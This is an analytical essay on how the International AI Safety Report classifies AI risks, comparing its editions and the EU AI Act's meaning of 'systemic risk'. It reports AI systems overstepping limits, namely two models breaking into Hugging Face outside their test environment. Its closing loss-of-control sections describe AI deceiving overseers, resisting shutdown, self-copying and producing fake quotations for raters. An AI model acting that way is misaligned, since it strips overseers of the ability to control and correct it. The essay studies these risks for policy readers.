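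| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Established | Known cases of harm, extent unclear |
| Malfunctions | Bias | Established | Frequent, by race, gender, age, disability and politics |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Emerging | Beyond the systems of the time; future likelihood disputed |
| Systemic | Labour market risks | Emerging | Rapid adoption; economists divided on job losses |
| Systemic | Global AI research and development divide | – | Work concentrated in a few Western countries and China |
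| Systemic | Market concentration and single points of failure | – | High concentration; no settled way to model failures |
| Systemic | Risks to the environment | – | Fast-growing energy use; little company data |
| Systemic | Risks to privacy | Established | Leaks shown in research; no widespread violations found |
| Systemic | Copyright infringement | – | Unsettled law and active lawsuits |

The dashes are a minor concern, because both lists begin with "these include" and so are incomplete. Some of the unlisted risks had solid evidence. Google reported 14.3 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions for 2023, 48% more than in 2019, and attributed the rise to its data centres. Three companies controlled 67% of the world's cloud computing. "Established" is also a weaker word than it looks, since privacy violations are on the established list even though the executive summary says researchers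 had found no evidence of widespread ones.

The labels also go out of date quickly. In January 2025, the report listed hacking as an emerging risk. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that criminal groups and attackers associated with states were "actively using general-purpose AI in their operations".

The main effect of the grouping is that every group includes both risks that have "already materialised" and risks that might do so in the next few years, according to the 2025 executive summary. Deepfake pornography is in the same group as biological attack, and bias is in the same group as loss of control. A section on jobs covers both a 5.2% fall in the monthly earnings of writers on one online platform, four months after the release of ChatGPT, and the possibility that work will largely disappear. In the interim report, Bengio had made a similar remark only about malicious use, which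 ranged from scams to things that some experts expected in the coming years.

So neither camp of 2023 has its own chapter, and neither can comfortably skip one. A reader concerned about discrimination who turns to the chapter on malfunctions finds about eight pages on bias, followed by about ten on loss of control.

The older division returns in the summaries, which more ministers probably read. It appears in the two lists in the key findings and again in the conclusion. There Bengio and his colleagues say that general-purpose AI "is already causing harm today", and give deepfakes, scams and biased outputs as examples. They then turn to the worst that could happen: large-scale unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism, and humanity losing control of AI. These include one risk from each of the three groups, so the scheme is still there, but the conclusion puts present harms first and possible disasters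 second.

Still, this grouping is more careful than "near-term" and "long-term" were. The writers sort risks by the strength of the evidence and treat timing as a separate question. Some experts think the emerging risks are decades away, while others think they are a few years away. Prunkl and Whittlestone had asked in 2020 for this separation between how certain a risk is and how far off it is.

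### Where the three groups may have come from

The passages that introduce the three groups don't credit any earlier scheme, including the two most similar ones, which appear in the 2019 essay and the British discussion paper. Any claim that the report's grouping came from an earlier scheme is therefore an inference based on similarity.

The closest match is *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, published on the website Lawfare in February 2019. They wrote that people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, which drew attention to the immediate cause of a harm and away from the conditions that had made it likely. They proposed adding a third category, "structure". For example, better AI might help a country find its rival's hidden nuclear forces. Both sides would then have reason to be nervous in a crisis, even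 though nobody had misused the software and it had not failed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories of misuse, accident and structure correspond closely to the report's malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. But their structural category covers both how AI changes the world and how competition between companies or countries changes how carefully people build AI. The report's systemic risks are almost all effects of AI on the world. The report discusses competitive pressure elsewhere, as a condition that makes other risks worse.

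*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also sorts risks by cause and has a category called "malicious use". It separates disasters that somebody intends from those that arise by accident, from competition or from within the AI itself. It covers only catastrophes, however, so it leaves out discrimination and copyright. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote for the interim and 2025 reports.

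The evidence is better for borrowing from the British discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, which Bengio had helped to review. Its chapter on risks has four headings: cross-cutting risk factors, societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The interim report uses the first word for word, but the other three fit less well. The British paper put bias under societal harms, along with job losses and a degraded information environment, and gave loss of control its own heading. Those two headings roughly matched the two camps, since researchers focused on present harms would have turned to societal harms and those focused on catastrophic risks to loss of control.

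Six months later, Bengio and his writers had moved bias, previously listed under societal harms, and loss of control, which had its own heading, into a single group called malfunctions. They may have wanted to stop the headings from matching the camps, or may just have found this grouping tidier, since in both cases a system does something its makers did not want. No known public statement settles the question.

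### A rival with seven domains

In August 2024, between the interim report and the 2025 report, Peter Slattery and colleagues released the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. They collected 777 risks from 43 existing classifications, then sorted them in two ways at once. One scheme is about causes. It records whether a human or an AI brings about the harm, whether on purpose or not, and whether before or after the system is in use. The other is about subject matter and has seven domains:

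- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Discrimination therefore shares a domain only with toxic content, while an AI that pursues its own goals falls several domains away, under system safety. Researchers who study present harms might well prefer this, because nobody has to decide whether a prejudiced chatbot is malfunctioning before classifying the risk. Awkward cases are also easier to classify, because a hacker's theft of medical records and an accidental leak can both go under privacy, with different labels for intention.

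The MIT scheme is longer and more complex than the report's. A database can give every risk several labels and let users search by any of them, but a printed report has to place each section in a single chapter. A busy official can also remember three groups more easily than 777 entries. In the chapter on risk management, Bengio and his colleagues describe a risk taxonomy as a way to organise risks "across multiple dimensions", which fits the MIT scheme better than their own.

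### Four cases near the borders

When the report sorts risks, a person's intention in effect counts for more than a system's failure. Suppose a criminal copies a woman's voice from her videos and rings her father to ask for money. Bengio and his colleagues put this under harm to individuals through fake content, an easy choice because the caller plainly intends harm. The case is slightly harder if the caller also had to trick a chatbot into writing the script. The developer had trained the chatbot to refuse, so by the glossary's definition it also malfunctioned when it complied. The report discusses such broken safeguards mainly in its chapter on risk management and leaves the crime under malicious use.

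Suppose a company asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, and it ranks some of them unfairly. If nobody intended this, it is bias and therefore a malfunction. The report cites studies in which AI models screening CVs often favoured white women's names over Black women's names. If the employer had told the chatbot to put older people last, the system did what its user intended, so it did not malfunction. Whether this is malicious use depends on whether an employer who wants a younger workforce is trying "to intentionally cause harm", which many such employers would sincerely deny. The case could also become systemic if thousands of firms bought the same model and the same people were turned down everywhere. In its discussion of market concentration, the report says that "inherent biases" in widely adopted systems could cause failures across several industries at once.

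Suppose hundreds of hospitals use one model to help with diagnosis, and an update makes it misread a common test. In one hospital, this would be a reliability issue. In hundreds, the same fault is a single point of failure, which the report defines as a part whose failure disrupts the entire larger system, and classes as a systemic risk. This fits poorly with the glossary, where systemic risks go "beyond the capabilities of individual models", because here an individual model failed. The classification is still useful because better testing can reduce faults in the model, but only a choice of suppliers or a working fallback protects hospitals from all having the same fault at once.

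Finally, a stalker gives a chatbot a woman's anonymous posts and photographs and asks who she is and where she lives. This is clearly malicious use by the glossary's definition, but the report covers it under privacy, which it puts in the systemic group. The report divides privacy into training risks (a model reveals personal data it learned from), use risks (it leaks what a user told it) and intentional harm risks, which include the stalker. Models can often infer drug habits or sexual preferences, for example, even from redacted text. Two of these three categories look like malfunctions and the third is malicious use, so hardly anything in the section is systemic in the report's own sense. Perhaps the report keeps privacy in one place because the same laws and specialists deal with all of it. That would be sensible, but it sorts risks by subject, as MIT does, rather than by cause.

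None of this harms readers much, because the sections refer to one another and a reader looking for information on stalking will find it. It would matter more if a government assigned each group of risks to a different department, because any of the three departments, or none, could then be responsible for unfair hiring.

### Is bias a malfunction?

For researchers who study present harms, the hardest part of the scheme to accept is probably its classification of bias as a malfunction. The word suggests an accidental fault in an otherwise sound machine. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors wrote that AI's harms came from the acts of people and corporations. On that view, a system that discriminates may be doing what its makers' choices and an unequal society have equipped it to do.

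The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines bias as "systematic errors" that favour certain groups or worldviews, but many of the causes it lists are not errors in the ordinary sense. Developers train models on text that is mostly in English and reflects Western cultures. Companies choose content filters that fit particular worldviews. A model trained on a firm's past hiring will prefer the sort of person the firm used to hire, because it accurately reproduces the pattern in its data. The report gives lending in the United States as another example, where models trained on records of unfair mortgage financing for minorities can repeat the unfairness.

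Calling something a malfunction also requires an idea of what working properly means, and there are several such ideas for fairness. The International AI Safety Report mentions an "impossibility theorem", according to which a system may be unable to meet every fairness criterion at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two groups of 100 people apply for jobs, and 50 in group A are suitable but, because of worse schooling, only 20 in group B. A program finds 80% of the suitable people in each group, and 80% of those it shortlists from each group are suitable. The program treats the groups equally by those two criteria, but it shortlists 20% of the unsuitable people in group A and only 5% of those in group B.

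| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 10 | 4 |
| Unsuitable applicants in all | 50 | 80 |
| Share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 20% | 5% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. Correcting that would create a gap in one of the two figures that were equal before. Whether the program is malfunctioning depends on which kind of fairness the employer chooses or the law requires. Some researchers think the conflict is milder in practice, and the International AI Safety Report cites studies in which reducing bias lowered accuracy only slightly. But it also says that fairness has no universally agreed definition.

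One reply to the objection is that calling bias a malfunction implies that nobody intended the harm, not that nobody is to blame for it. A car maker that skimps on brakes is responsible for the crash even though it did not want one. The report makes a similar point about reliability, blaming problems partly on the incentive to release products before they are adequately tested. The label may even help victims, since a company is expected to repair a faulty product, whereas a "societal harm" can easily be left with nobody responsible for fixing it. The label also does not seem to have narrowed the section, which covers race, gender, age, disability, politics and combinations of these, as well as newer findings such as that models respond differently to African American English. The section also calls for affected communities to take part in decisions and describes attempts at correction that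 went wrong, as when Google's Gemini produced pictures of women of colour as American senators of the 1800s.

On balance, the objection holds against the definition but mostly fails against the report's text. The definition doesn't cover a hiring system that discriminates when its developer or the employer neither wants discrimination nor minds it. The system operates as intended, nobody is using it to hurt anyone, and one firm's hiring is too small to be systemic. Read strictly, the three definitions therefore leave out what is probably the most common kind of case.

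### A list without a ranking

Catastrophic-risk researchers have a different reason to complain, because the table of contents gives copyright infringement the same rank as biological attack and loss of control, which some experts think could end in human extinction. The length of a section doesn't indicate the importance of the risk either. The longest of the 13 sections, at about 11 pages, is on the environment, though Bengio and his colleagues describe AI as a "moderate but rapidly growing" contributor to environmental damage. The section on biological and chemical attacks has about nine pages.

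The sections give some information about severity, as that phrase about the environment shows, but the report does not compare severity across them. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It also describes the risk matrix, a chart that many industries use to rank dangers by likelihood and impact, but does not include one for its own 13 risks.

The writers had some justification for not ranking the risks. Expert opinion on the probability of loss of control ranged from implausible to likely, so placing it at any single point on a chart would have meant taking a side. Comparing a small chance of catastrophe with the certainty of many people being treated unfairly also requires a value judgement, and the governments that commissioned the report had asked for evidence without policy advice. The writers acknowledge in the chapter on risk management that "it is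 not always clear which are the most likely or impactful risks".

But officials with limited money still have to rank the risks, and the report leaves them to do it with less expertise than its writers had. It could have given ranges, or shown how a cautious and a sceptical expert would each fill in the chart. An unranked list was safer for a team that included both Russell and Narayanan, because it avoided saying whether extinction ranked above or below present harms, a question that divides present-harm and catastrophic-risk researchers.

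### What became of the cross-cutting factors

Besides the three groups, the interim report described "cross-cutting risk factors", characteristics of general-purpose AI that raise the probability or severity of "not one but several risks". The technical factors in the executive summary were that developers struggle to make systems behave as intended, that they understand little of how the systems work inside, and that companies were building agents, which act with less human oversight. The societal factors were that regulation may lag behind the technology and that competition gives developers an incentive to release products quickly.

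This heading is gone from the 2025 report. All five points are still there, however, in a section called "General challenges for risk management and policymaking", again with a technical and a societal half. Bengio and his colleagues also list three technical problems that the interim report's summary had left out but its full chapter on risks had already covered:

- People use the same system for so many purposes that nobody can test them all.
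- Tests before release miss dangers that appear later, which the writers call an "evaluation gap".
- A flaw in one popular system can reach users all over the world at once.

The corresponding section in the 2026 report is "Technical and institutional challenges". The factors very likely became these challenges, judging by how closely the two overlap, though nobody says so explicitly.

These points moved from the chapter on risks to the one on managing risks, so a reader who goes only to the first will now learn less about them. The move has some logic, since a race between companies harms people only when it leads to a bad product. In the interim report, competition was part of the explanation of why AI is dangerous, whereas since 2025 it has been an obstacle that officials meet when they try to make AI safer. Competition was the half of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "structure" that the systemic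 group had left out. It is also close to the behaviour of companies, which Gebru and her co-authors wanted governments to look at.

### From thirteen risks to eight

The 2026 report has the same three groups, with eight risks in them.

| 2025 report | 2026 report | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Renamed |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Renamed |
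| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Renamed |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Renamed |
| Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Renamed |
| Bias | – | Dropped |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Kept |
| Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Renamed |
| Global AI research and development divide | – | No section of its own |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | – | No section of its own |
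| Risks to the environment | – | Dropped |
| Risks to privacy | – | Dropped |
| Copyright infringement | – | Dropped |
| – | Risks to human autonomy | Added |

No heading in the new list explicitly merges two old ones. Bengio and colleagues say the list is shorter because they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks". Their footnote on the exclusions lists the four risks marked as dropped, but not the research divide or market concentration, which also lost their sections. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw still counts "concentration of power" among the challenges the edition reviews.

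The one addition, a section on human autonomy, is surprising in a list of frontier risks. It covers people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its answers without enough scrutiny. The section also covers companion apps, which had tens of millions of users. A small share of those users showed signs of growing loneliness. These effects are already reaching ordinary people, and a companion app does not need the most capable model on the market. Researchers who study present harms could fairly ask why the report left discrimination out of its emerging risks when it included loneliness.

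Most of the cuts were to systemic risks, which went from six to two. Malfunctions went from three to two, while malicious use kept all four of its risks and now makes up half the list. All four risks described as emerging in the 2025 key findings remain, but only two of the four established ones do, fake content and reliability. This is roughly what one would expect given the new scope.

The definition of systemic risk also changed. In 2025 it covered the "development and deployment" of general-purpose AI, but in 2026 it covers only risks that result from "widespread deployment". Several of the missing topics are largely about development. Copyright disputes often start with training data, and the research divide is about who can afford to build a model. It is unknown whether the writers changed the definition to suit the list or simply shortened it.

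The discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, moved from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing risks, as the cross-cutting factors had. Loss of control, previously grouped with reliability and bias, is now grouped only with reliability.

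## Does "systemic risk" mean the same in the report as in European law?

The 2025 report uses "systemic risks" to mean effects of AI on society that no single model accounts for, such as widespread job losses. European law uses the term for dangers that come from the abilities of the most advanced models, such as helping somebody to make a biological weapon. Companies whose models are classed as posing systemic risk have extra legal duties in the EU. An official who knows only one meaning can easily misread a document that uses the other.

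### A term from banking

Economists used the phrase long before AI researchers did. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, note that in finance it usually refers to the possible collapse of a whole financial system through interconnected failures. For example, if bank A cannot repay the €10 billion it owes bank B, and B has only €8 billion of its own money to absorb the loss, B fails too and its lenders face losses. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators drew up lists of "systemically important" banks and made them hold more capital. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), co-written by Daron Acemoglu, a senior adviser on the 2025 report, showed that dense links between banks help them absorb small shocks but can spread large ones.

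The EU then brought the phrase into technology law. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. A platform can do this damage without any chain of failures, because it has so many users.

The 2025 report comes closest to the banking sense in its section on market concentration. It warns that if finance, healthcare and other critical sectors all rely on a few models, a problem with one model could affect all of those sectors. Most of the report's other systemic risks do not depend on this kind of failure. For example, a data centre's emissions do harm even when all its machines are working properly.

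### The two definitions side by side

The 2025 glossary places systemic risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems". Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act has three conditions, and the first points almost the opposite way:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
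- The impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer to the companies that build on the model, and on to their customers.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Britain defined "frontier" the same way. The EU, like Bengio, avoided the word "frontier" in naming its subject, but it included the idea in its definition of "systemic risk".

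The third condition keeps part of the term's banking sense. So does Recital 110, where the legislators' examples include a single event setting off a chain reaction that affects "an entire city".

The two definitions exclude each other if read literally, because a risk can't be both specific to what certain models can do and beyond what any individual model can do. In practice they overlap a little. For example, if a future model could do an accountant's whole job, the resulting unemployment would be a social effect that depended on a capability only the best models had.

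Bengio and his colleagues note in their glossary that the EU defines the term differently, and they quote the Act's definition as far as the words "having a significant impact". The quotation stops just before the part about fundamental rights and society as a whole, so the EU's meaning looks slightly narrower than it is.

The report's writers were well placed to notice the problem. In autumn 2024, while the report was still being written, the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The title page of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists Bengio as a chair and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 report, as a vice-chair. The interim report had already used "systemic risks" in its own sense in May 2024. No known public statement explains why the writers kept the term.

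### Which models the law covers

Testing whether a model has high-impact capabilities is difficult, so Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about a month to do that many. A developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users.

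The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* web page, the figure is an initial one that "should be adjusted over time" as algorithms and hardware improve. By July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter, including Bengio, thought adjusting it was becoming urgent. Their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that they had drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". So within six months Bengio had put his name to a document that used "systemic risk" broadly and to another that argued for a narrow use. The two positions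 are consistent if a law needs a tighter definition than a survey of research does.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that definitions in a statute set the limits of the law and of an agency's power to enforce it. If the Commission misclassifies a model, a company may have to do months of testing, or may escape it. A similar mistake in the report, such as putting copyright under the wrong heading, would only send a few readers to the wrong chapter.

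Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

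Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for certain high-risk systems were moved to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The first group includes software for sorting job applicants. The EU can already act against a developer that neglects the danger of biological weapons, but its main rules on hiring software won't apply until December 2027.

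### What developers must assess

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. A developer can comply with the Act in some other way, but the Code is the most detailed account of what the EU expects. For any model with systemic risk, developers who sign it must always assess four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
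- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, using a longer list of examples such as privacy, the environment, non-discrimination, economic security and concentration of power. An example from this list counts as a systemic risk only if the developer finds that it meets the conditions in Article 3(65).

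The table places six risks under both vocabularies.

| Risk | Group in the 2025 report | Place in the EU's Code |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Malicious use | Always assessed |
| Cyberattack | Malicious use | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Always assessed |
| Job loss | Systemic | Not named; the nearest example is economic security |
| Environmental damage | Systemic | An example to consider |
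| Market concentration | Systemic | Not named; the nearest example is concentration of power |

Harmful manipulation, the fourth risk on the Code's compulsory list, comes under malicious use in the report. There is therefore no overlap between the Code's four compulsory risks and the report's six systemic risks. Copyright is a partial exception because the Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy, though it does not call copyright a systemic risk.

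Most of the report's systemic risks would probably not meet the Act's first condition either. A data centre's electricity use depends largely on a model's size and number of users, and much less on whether the model can find flaws in software. Market concentration comes mainly from cost. The 2025 report includes an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million to train, compared with $930 for the first model of its general type in 2017. Freelance writers were already losing income to the ChatGPT of early 2023, which is now far behind the most advanced models.

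The two lists also lead to different amounts of work. For each compulsory risk, a developer has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each level would need. For other risks, it may use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable. In both cases, a developer that signs the Code promises not to release a model unless it judges the risks acceptable.

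European law and the report would classify an incident from July 2026 differently. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own initiative and outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. For the AI Office, the break-in bears on two compulsory systemic risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The report would class it as a malfunction, because nobody had intended it.

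According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the Code included violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, among the core risks, but the third draft moved them to the group that developers assess only if they find them. The drafters explained that people put general-purpose AI to many uses that its developer knows nothing about, so responsibility should lie with the companies that build products on it. That argument is reasonable for a hiring tool, whose seller can see which applicants it rejects, but weaker if the bias is in the underlying model, since hundreds of sellers would then each have to find and correct the same fault. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that enforcement was about to begin, its summary of what the most advanced developers must address again included fundamental rights, according to Xinhua.

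### Two officials read the same sentence

A briefing note containing the sentence "systemic risks from AI are growing" could reach both an official at the AI Office and one at a national labour ministry.

The AI Office official thinks of the newest models. She asks whether any has become better at planning a biological attack or evading human oversight, sends the developers questions about their tests, and considers whether a developer should delay a release.

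Her colleague at the ministry is using the 2025 report, so he thinks of employment. He finds a survey in which 27% of firms using AI had replaced some of their workers' tasks with it, but only 5% reported a change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases. He also reads that there is little evidence on which policies, including retraining, protect workers. He might sensibly commission a survey of local employers before funding any such policy.

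Both understand the sentence correctly by their own definitions, but it could be true for one and false for the other. If no company released a more capable model in a given year but twice as many firms adopted the existing ones, systemic risks would probably grow in the report's sense and hardly at all in the EU's. The more serious danger is that the ministry hears that the EU now regulates "systemic risk" and assumes this covers job losses, when nothing on the Code's compulsory list would require a developer to estimate how many people its model will put out of work.

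### Attempts to settle the meaning

Uuk and colleagues studied how academics describe systemic risks from AI. They collected 1,781 documents from three databases, and three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts. The team kept 86 documents and drew from them 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility for harm. Two of the team, Lucia Velasco and Carina Prunkl, also wrote for editions of Bengio's report.

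Uuk and colleagues adopted the Act's definition, but their categories are far broader than the Code's compulsory list. They include loss of control, warfare, discrimination, concentrated power, and harm to the economy, the environment and animals. The categories are broad partly because the researchers also searched for terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact", so a paper could qualify without using the words "systemic risk". The study is therefore a useful overview of the large-scale harms that academics have written about, but weak evidence of what the term means. It was also a rapid first review, and the researchers did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible.

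They did find that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. This description fits job losses and pollution, and therefore the report's meaning of "systemic risk", much better than it fits a banking crisis. It is also in some tension with the Code, whose drafters treated the ability to strike quickly as one sign that a risk is systemic.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave its study participants the Act's definition and sorted the risks the Act mentions into four categories. Three of them roughly match the Code's compulsory list: disruption of critical sectors (including by cyberattack), damage to democratic processes, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The fourth is harmful bias and discrimination, whereas the Code's fourth is loss of control. Recital 110 mentions both, so either choice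 is defensible, and the Code's drafters had to decide between the main concerns of the two camps of 2023.

### A third of the report, or its leftovers?

The broad sense of "systemic" gave social harms a prominent place in the 2025 report. They had one of the three main headings and six of the 13 risks, in sections with the same format as the one on biological attack. The word also sounds more serious than "social" or "indirect". The group includes some of what Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had complained about in 2023, including the concentration of power in a few companies and the treatment of the workers who prepare training data.

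The report defines systemic risks mainly by what they are not, which is how people usually define a category for whatever is left over. Copyright, carbon emissions and unemployment have little in common except that they don't fit the other categories. The report covers data workers' erratic hours and exposure to traumatic material in its section on the global divide in AI research. This material is hard to find there, because someone looking for labour exploitation would probably try the section on jobs first.

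The report also covers solutions unevenly. Privacy is the only one of the six systemic risks with its own section in the third chapter, which covers technical approaches to managing risk. This follows from the decision to leave out policy recommendations, because unemployment and market concentration mostly call for laws and public money, and the report could offer evidence on these but no advice. The conclusion also leaves systemic risks out of its sentence on present harm, although the report had already described the energy use and market concentration of the time at length.

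In 2025, social harms had equal space but a weaker position, and most of them lost that space in the 2026 edition. All four of the Code's compulsory risks have a section in that edition. Bengio's work on the Code may have influenced the selection of risks, but the focus on frontier AI would probably have produced much the same list anyway.

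## How does the report speak of humans losing control of AI?

Loss of control divided the two camps of 2023 more sharply than any other risk. The International AI Safety Report had to define an event that had never happened and that some experts thought never would. The definition changes in each edition, and each version covers a slightly different set of events.

### The definitions of 2024 and 2025

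In the interim report, Bengio and his colleagues wrote of "potential future scenarios" in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if it becomes clear that the agents are causing harm. In the January 2025 report, they wrote instead of "hypothetical" scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

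The change from "society" to "anyone" probably matters most. If a company firmly controlled a powerful AI system and used it in defiance of courts and parliaments, the case would arguably meet the 2024 definition, because society couldn't meaningfully constrain the system. It wouldn't meet the 2025 definition, because the company's directors would still be in control. The 2024 wording is therefore closer to what Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had feared, power held by a few people. The 2025 wording is closer to an older fear of a machine that nobody can switch off, which both editions trace to pioneers of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

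The 2025 definition also requires the loss of control to look lasting. A chatbot that insults people for an afternoon before engineers switch it off does not meet the definition, because the engineers had a clear way to regain control. The definition no longer mentions harm, so an AI system that escaped and then did little would still count. The interim report made a similar point separately, saying that a lack of control "is not intrinsically harmful" but makes various harms more likely.

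No known public statement explains the rewording. The 2025 version is easier to apply, partly because it now also defines "control" as the ability to oversee a system and to correct or stop it when it misbehaves.

### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In an active case, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In a passive case, people hand over important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check properly, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Research on "automation bias" has found many cases of people complacently following a machine's recommendation. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

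The report then divides active cases by whether somebody intended them. A person could tell a capable system to resist all interference and ignore later instructions, out of malice or out of a belief that AI ought to take over. The second motive is somewhat plausible, since the report quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession". But there is little evidence on how many people would act on either motive.

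Most of the section is about active loss of control that nobody intended. For this to happen, an AI system would need abilities that could undermine human control, and it would have to use them. The report lists ten such abilities, including deception, persuasion, hacking and making copies of itself. Tests of o1, OpenAI's newest system at the time, found rudimentary versions of several. The usual explanation for why a system might use them is misalignment, a tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values.

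Researchers had already seen misalignment on a small scale. In one study, people with too little time rated an AI system's summaries. The summaries grew more convincing and less true, and some contained fake quotations that the raters took for real. In another, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin that was always in the same spot in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

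The argument that an AI system might resist being switched off is partly mathematical. In simplified models, a system can achieve most goals more reliably if nobody can interrupt it. As one researcher put it, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." The International AI Safety Report adds that some of the key models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way, so the results don't show that systems are likely to resist shutdown in practice.

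Each edition gives passive loss of control less space than the one before. The interim report mentions "pressures to delegate decisions" immediately after the definition, then discusses automated decisions in government, courts and armed forces. The 2025 report gives the passive kind one main paragraph and acknowledges near the end of the section that it has received very little study. The 2026 report mentions it only in a footnote, which refers readers to the section on human autonomy for "similar scenarios". This is unfortunate, because researchers who study present harms would recognise this kind at once. A small example is an official who rejects a benefit claim on a computer's recommendation and can't explain why.

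### Where the word "extinction" appears

The table shows how often three words appear in each edition's section on loss of control. The sections differ in length, and the 2025 one is about ten pages long.

| Word | Interim report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extinction" | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| "Catastrophic" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "Existential" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interim report uses "extinction" once, in a quotation from the statement that Bengio and many others signed in May 2023. The 2025 section uses the word five times, once in the same quotation and four times in the phrase "marginalisation or extinction". Marginalisation would leave people alive but with little say in what happens, so the phrase is easier to accept than "extinction" alone. The section also attributes this view to others, stating that "some experts give credence to" such outcomes. It adds that losing control need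 not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

The two editions treat the 2023 statement differently. In the interim report, Bengio and his colleagues noted that the signatories had warned of extinction "without explicitly referring to loss of control". Eight months later, they wrote that loss of control was "among the concerns" that had led people to sign, and that the signatories included the heads of leading AI companies. The later wording presents the statement as evidence of serious worry, whereas the interim wording gives a sceptic a reason to set it aside. Neither passage mentions that Bengio, the report's Chair, signed the statement.

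None of the three words appears in the 2025 report's key findings, executive summary or introduction. The key findings use the phrase "societal-scale harm", which also covers mass job losses, hacking and biological attacks. The executive summary refers to the "high potential severity" of loss of control without explaining what a severe case would be. The interim summary was similarly general, with a heading about "severe risks to individual and public safety and wellbeing". A minister who read only the summary in 2025 would have learned that losing control of AI might be very bad, but not that some experts thought it might kill everyone.

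Nobody has given a reason for these choices. "Existential" had become hard to use neutrally, because Kamala Harris had publicly questioned who gets to apply it and many readers associated it with longtermism. But the writers may have thought that the most speculative outcomes belonged in the full section, which had room for the qualifications.

### Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe

Bengio and his colleagues report three expert views on the likelihood of loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, some likely, and others see it as "a modest-likelihood risk" that warrants attention because it could be so severe. In the interim report, the third group had called it a *low*-likelihood risk. The writers don't explain the change or attach a number to either word, so readers can't tell whether anyone's estimate had risen.

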